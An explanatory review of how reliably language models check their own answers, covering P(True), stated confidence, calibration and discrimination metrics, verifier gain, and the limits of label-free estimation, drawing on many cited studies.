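# Reliability of language models verifying their own outputs

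## What does it mean for a language model to check its own answer?

In self-verification, a language model judges whether its own answer is correct without being given the true answer. A person can request this by asking a chatbot "are you sure?", and a program can do it by sending each answer back to the model and acting on the verdict. The verdict can be a probability, a confidence written in words, a critique, or a choice of one attempt over the others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models grade their own answers, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

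### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically 50,000 to 200,000 long, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

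Here z is the score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service program with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
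| ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so this program would deny the request about once in fifty runs at a temperature of 1, and about four times as often at a temperature of 2. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, repeating the process until it produces a stop token. One question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and an unlucky draw early on can make the rest of the answer wrong.

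Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens (or adding their logarithms) gives the answer likelihood, the probability the model assigned to that string while producing it. This is a natural first estimate of confidence and requires no extra model run, but it measures the probability of one particular wording. Kadavath and colleagues note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, yet the probability is split between them. Outside users also often cannot see or adjust token probabilities. Barolo reports that GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of Claude 5 Sonnet. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users post error messages refusing token probabilities for several GPT-5 models.

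Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which mostly just continues text, so it extends an instruction rather than following it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Barolo's account, developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. People then rank alternative responses, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards responses that this network scores highly. Recent reasoning models go through a further stage that rewards correct final answers in subjects like mathematics and code. Every stage shifts the token probabilities, so an assistant's probabilities reflect which responses were rewarded as well as how text tends to continue. When the model checks its own answer, its verdict comes from these same probabilities.

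### One question, four checks

Kadavath and colleagues illustrate one of their methods with the question of who was the third president of the United States. They list five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. Jefferson is correct, but a user who asked only once could have received Monroe.

To switch a model from generating an answer to judging it, a program gives the model a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks for an assessment. The prompt changes, but the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same.

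The most compact check is a true/false probability, P(True). The prompt offers "True" and "False" as options and breaks off just before the reply. The model need not write anything, because the program can read the probabilities of the two options directly. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, pools the scores of the various spellings of each word and converts the difference:

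P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of True − score of False)))

A tie gives 0.5, and a one-point lead for "True" gives 0.73. For Monroe, a good judge should give a value well below 0.5.

A model states its confidence by writing out an estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with no explanation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and also ask for a percentage. The model generates a written "90%" token by token, like any other text, and it need not match the P(True) that the same model would give for the same answer.

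A written critique puts reasons before the verdict. For the Monroe answer, a useful critique would list Washington, Adams and Jefferson in order and place Monroe fifth. The extra text helps because, as Barolo explains, a model replying at once has to fit its whole computation into a token or two, while written steps spread it over many. But every sentence of the critique is also generated text and can be wrong. A critique that began by stating that Monroe succeeded Adams would end up endorsing the mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the general point that an overconfident error early in a chain of reasoning often leads to an incorrect final response.

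The last form of checking is choosing among several samples. The simplest rule is a vote, which Jefferson wins with two of the five. Alternatively, the program can compute P(True) for each sample and keep the one with the highest value, or show the model the whole list and ask it to choose. Kadavath and colleagues combine the last two methods by showing the model all five samples and then asking whether one particular answer is true.

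Choosing among several samples doesn't help if they are all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Still, the disagreement among the answers is a useful warning sign that a single answer would not have given.

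### Right and wrong, accepted and rejected

Any of these checks can be reduced to a yes or no, if necessary by setting a cut-off on the score. Since the answer being checked can be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| "Thomas Jefferson" (right) | The user gets a right answer | The user loses a right answer, or waits for another attempt |
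| "James Monroe" (wrong) | A wrong answer goes out with approval | The check stops the error |

Rejecting a right answer usually wastes time or money, because the model tries again or a person reviews the answer. The harm from accepting a wrong answer depends on what is done with it, and the approval makes anyone less likely to check it again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that people tend to act on answers that sound confident and double-check hesitant ones. They cite invented court decisions and incorrect drug dosages as cases where a model gives no warning. When the output goes straight to another program, nobody reads it before it is used.

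How reliable an answer must be before it is worth acting on depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses c, and holding back gains nothing. Acting is then worthwhile on average only if the probability that the answer is right exceeds c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when an error loses as much as a success gains, and 90% when it loses nine times as much. In the second case, acting on answers that a check rates at 90% but that are right only 70% of the time does harm on average. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", which sets c to zero and makes any guess worthwhile. They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests teaches them to present guesses as confident answers.

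Sometimes rejecting a good answer does more harm than accepting a bad one. If a person wants ten rough ideas, or if thorough software tests will run afterwards, accepting a bad answer does little harm, while an overly strict check discards good answers.

### The judge has the author's weights

A model checking its own answer has the same stored knowledge it had while answering, whereas a human reviewer may know something the author does not. If the model never learned Kalai's birthday in training, it has no date to compare with its first answer when prompted again. Birthdays also follow no pattern it could reason from, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The result is a shared error, in which the same gap or false belief produces both the answer and the verdict.

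A model can also make mistakes that it has the information to correct. In the customer-service example, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the third-ranked token about one time in seven. "James Monroe" could likewise have been sampled by chance from a model that gives Jefferson the highest probability. If so, the same weights contain the information needed to reject it. Or the model may make an error at one step of its written reasoning and get that step right on a second pass.

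Phalod chose two multiple-choice tests with this contrast in mind. Errors on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, may come from slips in reasoning, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) separated right from wrong answers much better than a length-averaged answer likelihood for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and P(True) did clearly worse than the likelihood for two models. This pattern fits the idea of shared error but doesn't prove it because, as Phalod acknowledges, the tests also differ in other ways. The largest model had about 8 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

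A language model may not recognise its own writing. Kadavath and colleagues note that models typically have no explicit way of telling whether they generated a given token or received it from someone else. Chat systems do label which passages belong to the user and which to the assistant, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's. But whoever writes the prompt controls the label, so it doesn't prove that the model wrote the passage. In the same experiment, the researchers put every option of a multiple-choice question into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen.

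Style also does little to help a model recognize its own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, then asked every model whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing, and well over 90% of their picks were GPT or Claude models.

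*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites several other experiments with more favorable results, including one in which a small Llama model could pick out its own summaries without special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the findings mixed, with some models performing clearly above chance. Self-recognition seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the question is asked, which makes it a poor basis for a self-check.

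### Where self-checks come in

The most direct use of a self-check is deciding whether to answer. The system gives its answer if the check is favourable, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system can also generate several solutions and return the one that scores best in the check.

Coding agents, programs in which a model edits software and runs tools in a loop, mix self-checks with outside evidence. Hydari and Iqbal describe agents that write code, run it, read the error message and revise. The error message is outside evidence because it comes from running the code and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When the agent rereads its change and decides that the job is done, it is relying on self-verification. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence as the signal such a system uses to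 decide whether to act, ask the user or stop, so an overconfident mistake at one step carries into the next.

Self-checks can also supply training data. Barolo notes that the rankings used in post-training can come from AI evaluators instead of people. This is attractive for long proofs or large programs, where human graders may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one and a model's judgment may be the only affordable label. But the effects of accepting a wrong answer last longest when that answer is used for training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model generating training data can produce confident errors that a model then learns from in the next round of training.

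All of these uses depend on how accurate the verdict is, but developers rarely publish figures that would help users judge this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

A model's check of its own answer is useful only if the verdict adds information to the answer. If a model is right 95% of the time, a check that approves everything it writes will also be right 95% of the time, but it will be useless. Phalod sets a stricter standard, that a second pass through the model should do better than the answer likelihood, which is already available after the first pass.

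## How is the reliability of self-checking measured?

A yes-or-no check can make two kinds of mistakes, each with its own error rate. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Measuring either rate requires labels that show which answers are right. Most published scores combine the two rates into a single number, and some of these numbers depend heavily on how often the model's original answers were right.

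### Scoring a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It then checks its own answers, accepting 98% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 882 | 70 | 952 |
| Rejected | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The verdict is correct for 882 + 30 = 912 answers, so the check is 91.2% accurate, barely above the 90% accuracy of accepting every answer.

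Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

Here it is ½ × (98% + 30%) = 64%. Accepting everything scores 50%, and so does tossing a coin.

Verifier gain measures how much the check helps somebody who uses only the accepted answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced it in a study of 37 models:

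verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Of the 952 accepted answers, 882 are right, or 92.6%, so the gain is 2.6 points.

Now suppose a weaker model gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right, but its check has the same two acceptance rates. The check accepts 490 right answers and 350 wrong ones.

| | 900 right | 500 right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the check | 91.2% | 64.0% |
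| Balanced accuracy | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 92.6% | 58.3% |
| Verifier gain | 2.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 62.5% | 93.8% |

The check looks far worse by accuracy and far better by verifier gain, although only the base rate (the share of answers that were right before checking) has changed. Writing a for the base rate, T for the share of right answers accepted and F for the false acceptance rate, the gain works out as:

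verifier gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The gain is positive only if the check accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. It shrinks towards zero when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A small gain can therefore mean that the check is poor or that the model has few errors left to remove.

The invented rates are close to some real ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, then judge each answer Y or N. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 75.5% of all its answers were right, and keeping only the accepted ones would raise that share to about 82%.

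Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain for systems that keep sampling answers until the check accepts one. In their tests of 144 solver and verifier pairings, it predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three. But resampling only helps if the answers vary, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer just gives the check more chances to accept it. In the first example, if every question got the same answer on every attempt, resampling until acceptance would leave accuracy at 90%, and only a system that could decline to answer would gain the 2.6 points.

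The quantity T − F is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.28 in the example. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that when developers compare models by the share of answers a judge passes, the true difference between the models is multiplied by J. The check above accepts 95.2% of answers from the strong model and 84% from the weak one, so a 40-point difference in accuracy appears as an 11-point difference in acceptance rate.

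Collot and colleagues also describe a safety test in which two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). A judge that never flagged anything would have 91.7% accuracy, higher than either. They prefer A because it preserves more of the difference between models. For other purposes, the choice depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm, which balanced accuracy doesn't take into account.

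Self-checks can mislead in the same way. In Ye, Kim and colleagues' *LUMOS* (2026), the small open model OLMo 2 7B judged its own answers to multiple-choice questions about events after its training data ended. Its verdicts were 66.3% accurate, but only 33% of its answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 67%. Ye and colleagues also report that precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers accepted) were both below 16%. These figures can't all come from a single table of counts, so they are only a rough guide to how bad the check was.

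### Scoring a confidence

A check can also return a number, such as P(True), a stated percentage or an answer likelihood. The number is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency at every level:

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

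ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC measures discrimination, that is, how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUROC = Pr(a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one)

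*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win.

These measures can disagree completely. Here are three invented ways of assigning confidence to the same 1,000 answers, 900 of them right.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
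|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 90% to every answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Perfect ranking: 60% to every right answer, 50% to every wrong one | 0.41 | 0.169 | 1.00 |
| Two levels: 95% to 800 answers (760 right), 70% to 200 answers (140 right) | 0 | 0.080 | 0.72 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. The perfect ranking identifies every error, but a reader who treated its scores as probabilities would conclude that the model was guessing.

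The Brier score combines elements of both kinds of measure. *EpiCaR* (2026) splits it into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. It equals the calibration error (squared, unlike in the ECE) minus the resolution plus the uncertainty. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), or 0.09 for all three scores. The two-level score has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.01, so its Brier score is 0.08. The perfect ranking has the largest possible resolution, 0.09, but its calibration error of 0.169 makes its Brier score worse than the constant's. Because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate, a model that is almost always right can get a low Brier score with little ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and comparing Brier scores between models of different accuracy can mislead.

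Real scores show a milder form of the same conflict between ranking and calibration. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test, Gemma's answer likelihood separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74) but was worse calibrated (ECE 0.20 against 0.13). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports strong discrimination but high ECE across several model families.

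Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidences often have the wrong scale but may still rank answers sensibly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that AUROC is less useful for deployment because it doesn't show whether stated confidences match actual accuracy. Each position suits different users. A developer with some labelled answers can correct the scale. If every correct answer is scored 60% and every wrong one 50%, for instance, the developer can map those scores to 100% and 0%. No mapping can make a constant score separate correct answers from wrong ones. But a person who reads "90% sure" in a chat window has no labelled answers to correct the number with, and takes it as stated.

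ECE has weaknesses of its own. Researchers can choose how to divide answers into bins. *EpiCaR* uses bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 91% confidence and are all right, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 90% of the time, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

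Small samples add noise, and more data removes it slowly. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, shows that the error in estimating ECE from m labelled answers shrinks roughly as

(Lε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels. Wang puts the smallest reliable difference at just under 0.03 for MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and at 0.09 to 0.14 for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. These thresholds set an unknown constant in the formula to one, so they give only the order of magnitude. Even so, a paper that claims to have cut ECE by 0.02 on a few hundred questions has probably measured noise.

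### When the model may decline to answer

A system that abstains needs a confidence cut-off below which it withholds its answer. With the two-level score above and a cut-off of 90%, it would answer 800 questions and get 95% of them right, but it would also withhold 140 right answers. Raising the cut-off usually improves accuracy but reduces the number of questions answered. Researchers call this the accuracy–coverage trade-off, where coverage is the share of questions answered. "Coverage" can also mean the share of problems that at least one of several samples solves, so "answer rate" is less confusing here.

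How many right answers a model must discard to reduce its errors depends largely on discrimination, or how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gave to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the published results they reviewed for realistic factual questions, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated scores, but they show why good calibration alone doesn't let a model remove its errors without discarding many right answers.

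The area under the curve of error rate against answer rate summarises the trade-off across all possible cut-offs, and a smaller area is better. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that recalibration by isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed accuracies but never reverses the order of two answers, halved the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but reduced the area only from 0.079 to 0.076.

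### Testing on the wrong mistakes

Measuring a false acceptance rate requires a set of wrong answers. A researcher can easily get them by writing them, picking random wrong options from a multiple-choice test, or using another model's errors. But these are poor substitutes for the model's own errors, which are wrong answers that the model assigned enough probability to produce.

How reliable self-checking appears depends on which wrong answers the model is given to judge. For 1,929 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge its own answers and three kinds of wrong answer invented by GPT-4o. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 2% of the wrong answers from an unrelated subject, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, 31% of the plausible ones, and 59% of its own wrong answers. It accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition.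 A test that used only unrelated wrong answers would have made the check look almost perfect.

The gap between 31% and 59% could reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than Gemma favouring its own work. The invented answers covered all the questions, including many that Gemma could answer, while its own errors came only from questions it got wrong. When Gemma rejected an invented answer and offered a replacement, the replacement was right 83 to 89% of the time. Separating a model's general leniency from any special leniency towards its own errors requires a design like that of *Verification Mirage* (2026), which compares several verifiers on wrong answers from several models. For predicting how a self-check will perform in use, though, 59% is the relevant figure, because the only errors the model will be checking are its own.

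Even when a model is tested on errors it didn't make, its score depends on which model made them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions. All three caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the checker, it marked nearly every step as correct, so it had a high acceptance rate for correct steps regardless of who wrote them. Reporting only that rate would have made it look like an excellent verifier.

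### Graders and baselines

The labels can be wrong. Many benchmarks count an answer as right if it matches a reference string or shares enough words with it. Kumaran and colleagues compared exact matching with grades from GPT-4o. The two methods agreed on 93.2% of Gemma's first answers, which were typically one to three tokens long, but on only 83.8% of its second attempts, which tended to ramble.

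Random grading mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on the length of the answer are worse, because they can favour one confidence score over another. For example, multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower likelihoods. If the grader also tends to mark long answers as wrong, the likelihood will seem to predict errors partly because both depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that any bias shared by the grader and the confidence score distorts AUROC rankings. They also tested seven graders with eight confidence methods and found that language models used as graders had the least length bias. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing a favourable grader can improve the ranking even of a "confidence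 score" that is only the length of the answer. However, if the model that wrote the answers also grades them, the errors it makes in both roles end up in the labels.

Another common mistake is to compare a check that uses a lot of compute with a single answer that uses little. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and then either certifies it or declines to. Qwen3-14B, an open model, solved the problems and judged the steps, while another model did the rewriting. They used 100 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The first answers were right 56.3% of the time and the certified answers 87.6%, a gain of 31 points, but the system certified only 35% of its attempts.

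The step-by-step check took about 45,000 output tokens per problem, enough for roughly eight ordinary answers. So Gupta and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions on which enough of the samples agreed. This vote also answered 35% of the questions, and got 82.9% of those right. The step-by-step check's remaining advantage was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. Using the same number of output tokens to sample more answers produced nearly all of the apparent gain, and the test was too small to show whether checking the steps added anything.

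Results from the same experiments can be misread in two more ways. First, an answer can match the answer key even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. For 25 of the 105 certified answers, the final choice was right but an outside model rejected the argument, though that model could be wrong too, since no human checked it. Second, the system can decline an answer without the judge rejecting it. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed cases ended without an argument reaching any judge, because the rewriting step kept producing invalid output. Counting those cases as successful caution would overstate how often the judge rejected arguments.

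### Measuring without labels

Labels cost money, but Wang proves that, in the worst case, neither a model nor a second model can accurately estimate the first one's calibration without them. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 90%. If 90% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0, and if every answer is wrong, the ECE is 0.9. The questions, answers and confidences can be identical in both cases. So can any critiques, repeated samples or internal activations, because the model computes all of them from the questions alone. A method that uses only this material must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.45 in one of them, however many unlabelled answers it uses.

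In Wang's formal version, V is any estimate made without true labels, and for L of at least 1 the bound is:

worst-case average of |V − ECE| ≥ ½

The figure of ½ is slightly too high, because confidence and accuracy can differ by 1 only if the confidence is exactly 0 or 1. When every answer has confidence p, the two-world argument gives an error of max(p, 1 − p)/2, which is 0.45 in the example and never less than 0.25. Even an error of 0.25 is far too large for the estimate to be useful.

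The theorem assumes that no true labels enter the estimate, that the gap between confidence and accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, and that ECE is the quantity of interest. Smoothness matters little, since the gap can be constant in each of the two worlds. The result depends on the worst case, which allows the truth to be anything while the model's outputs stay fixed. This fairly describes guessing a stranger's birthday but not calculating 17 × 23, because the product is always 391 and a judge that multiplies correctly has in effect produced a label. Wang extends the bound to any judge model, however capable, but the extension holds only where the judge can't work out the truth or where nobody knows whether it can.

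The theorem also leaves open whether confidence tracks the correctness of single answers. Wang tested this, which required labels, and found that it did for three models on MMLU, with rank correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0.55 to 0.95. Wang also reports that confidence mostly failed to predict the size of the calibration gap, and presents this as confirmation of the theorem. That evidence is weak because the correlations compare bins instead of individual answers, and some of the reported values are consistent with a comparison of only three or four bins, which is too few to detect much.

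An assumption can sometimes replace labels. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a second, weaker model is calibrated and use it to correct a stronger one. In their example, the strong model predicts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%, while the calibrated model predicts 50% for every case. The strong model's predictions must therefore be too low on average. The smallest correction that resolves the conflict raises them to 20% and 80%. As long as the weaker model is calibrated, this lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 whatever the outcomes. When base models were used to correct their post-trained versions, the method cut ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. But labels are still needed to confirm that a given base model is calibrated on a new kind of question.

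Wang shows that testers need fewer labels to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) accurately if they choose which confidence levels to label instead of labelling answers at random. The estimation error then falls with the square root of the number of labels rather than the cube root. With 2,000 labels chosen this way on MMLU, the error in the estimated ECE was below 0.01 for all three models.

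## Can the probability a model puts on "true" be trusted?

P(True) is usually better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its value is often far from how often the answers are right. For some models and tasks, it carries no information. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022, with encouraging results on models that had not been post-trained.

### The 2022 experiments

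The first tests used multiple-choice questions, and the largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well when the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the model chose the new option too rarely. Picking the best of several options only requires comparing them, whereas a model checking its own answer has to decide whether that answer is right.

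So they asked about one answer at a time and defined P(True) as the probability the model gave to the option "(A) True". They first tried this on answers from existing tests, pairing each correct option with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

The main experiments used the models' own answers on five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a story (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8k) and short Python programs (HumanEval). The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

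When the prompt contained only six general examples written by hand, and none from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. The 52-billion-parameter model still gave right answers noticeably higher scores than wrong ones. Adding 20 examples from the same test made the scores reasonably well calibrated but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Those examples had to show which answers were true, so the good calibration depended on labelled data that a user asking a new kind of question doesn't have.

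Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to have more trouble judging its own answers than answers written by people. The model generated its answers because it rated them as plausible, so they may lie close to its borderline between valid and invalid. In line with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped considerably on the short-answer tasks, and less on word problems and programs. This gain has not appeared reliably in newer models. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had five models judge each of up to four samples, once alone and once alongside the other samples. Including the other samples raised the AUROC in 7 of 15 combinations of model and test and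 lowered it in 8.

In the 2022 study, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. The growing gap alone is weak evidence for that, because the gap is the verifier gain, which depends on the base rate. The smallest models got nearly everything wrong on the harder tasks, so the gap would have widened as larger models got some answers right, even if they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Larger models also had higher AUROCs in most cases, which is better evidence because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate in this way. Kapikiran and colleagues found no such trend with size among their five newer models.

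### What post-training does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. These models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were badly miscalibrated. This training tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward, so the model's answers get higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies.

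Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 95% to 76% and one of 99% to 86%, without changing how the options rank. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can fix.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later confirmed that instruction tuning harms calibration. Across six open models, it raised average accuracy by 3.7% but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%, and putting the question in a chat format added another 2.7% to ECE. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, reports that models are fairly well calibrated after their first stage of training, but that both reinforcement learning and written step-by-step reasoning can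 worsen calibration.

P(True) from post-trained models also ranks answers usefully but is poorly calibrated. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured it on paragraph-length answers to MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.22, while Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.20.

### Is it better than the answer likelihood?

Kadavath and colleagues found that the average likelihood of an answer's tokens, which requires no second pass, helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also measured how much a model's answers varied across 200 samples. On programming problems, this measure worked less well as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

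The May 2026 comparison by Phalod also included a likelihood summed over an answer's tokens, which was usually a stronger baseline for P(True) than the length-averaged likelihood. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that gained most from checking itself. The answer rate is the share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 10%.

| | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
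| AUROC, P(True) | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| AUROC, summed likelihood | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Answer rate, P(True) | 46% | 0.3% |
| Answer rate, summed likelihood | 33% | 12% |

P(True) did clearly better on the science questions but clearly worse on the common misconceptions. On the science questions, though, P(True) and the summed likelihood were scored on different sets of answers, because Phalod scored each likelihood on the answers that likelihood selected, and P(True) on the answers selected by the averaged likelihood. When Qwen answered 80% of the science questions, its error rate was 27% using P(True) and 24% using the summed likelihood, probably because the summed likelihood selected more right answers to begin with. For two smaller models, P(True) also had the higher AUROC on these questions, but the summed likelihood gave fewer errors on average across the possible cut-offs.

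In this test, a program chose each model's answer by scoring the text of each option separately and taking the highest, rather than having the model write one. Qwen got only 60% on ARC-Challenge this way. Some of its errors may come from the scoring rule rather than from what the model knows, and a self-check would easily catch those. Two other models got 28%, barely better than guessing among four options, so their poor self-checks are weak evidence about more capable systems. The results also depended on how the check was worded. On TruthfulQA, rephrasing it as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62.

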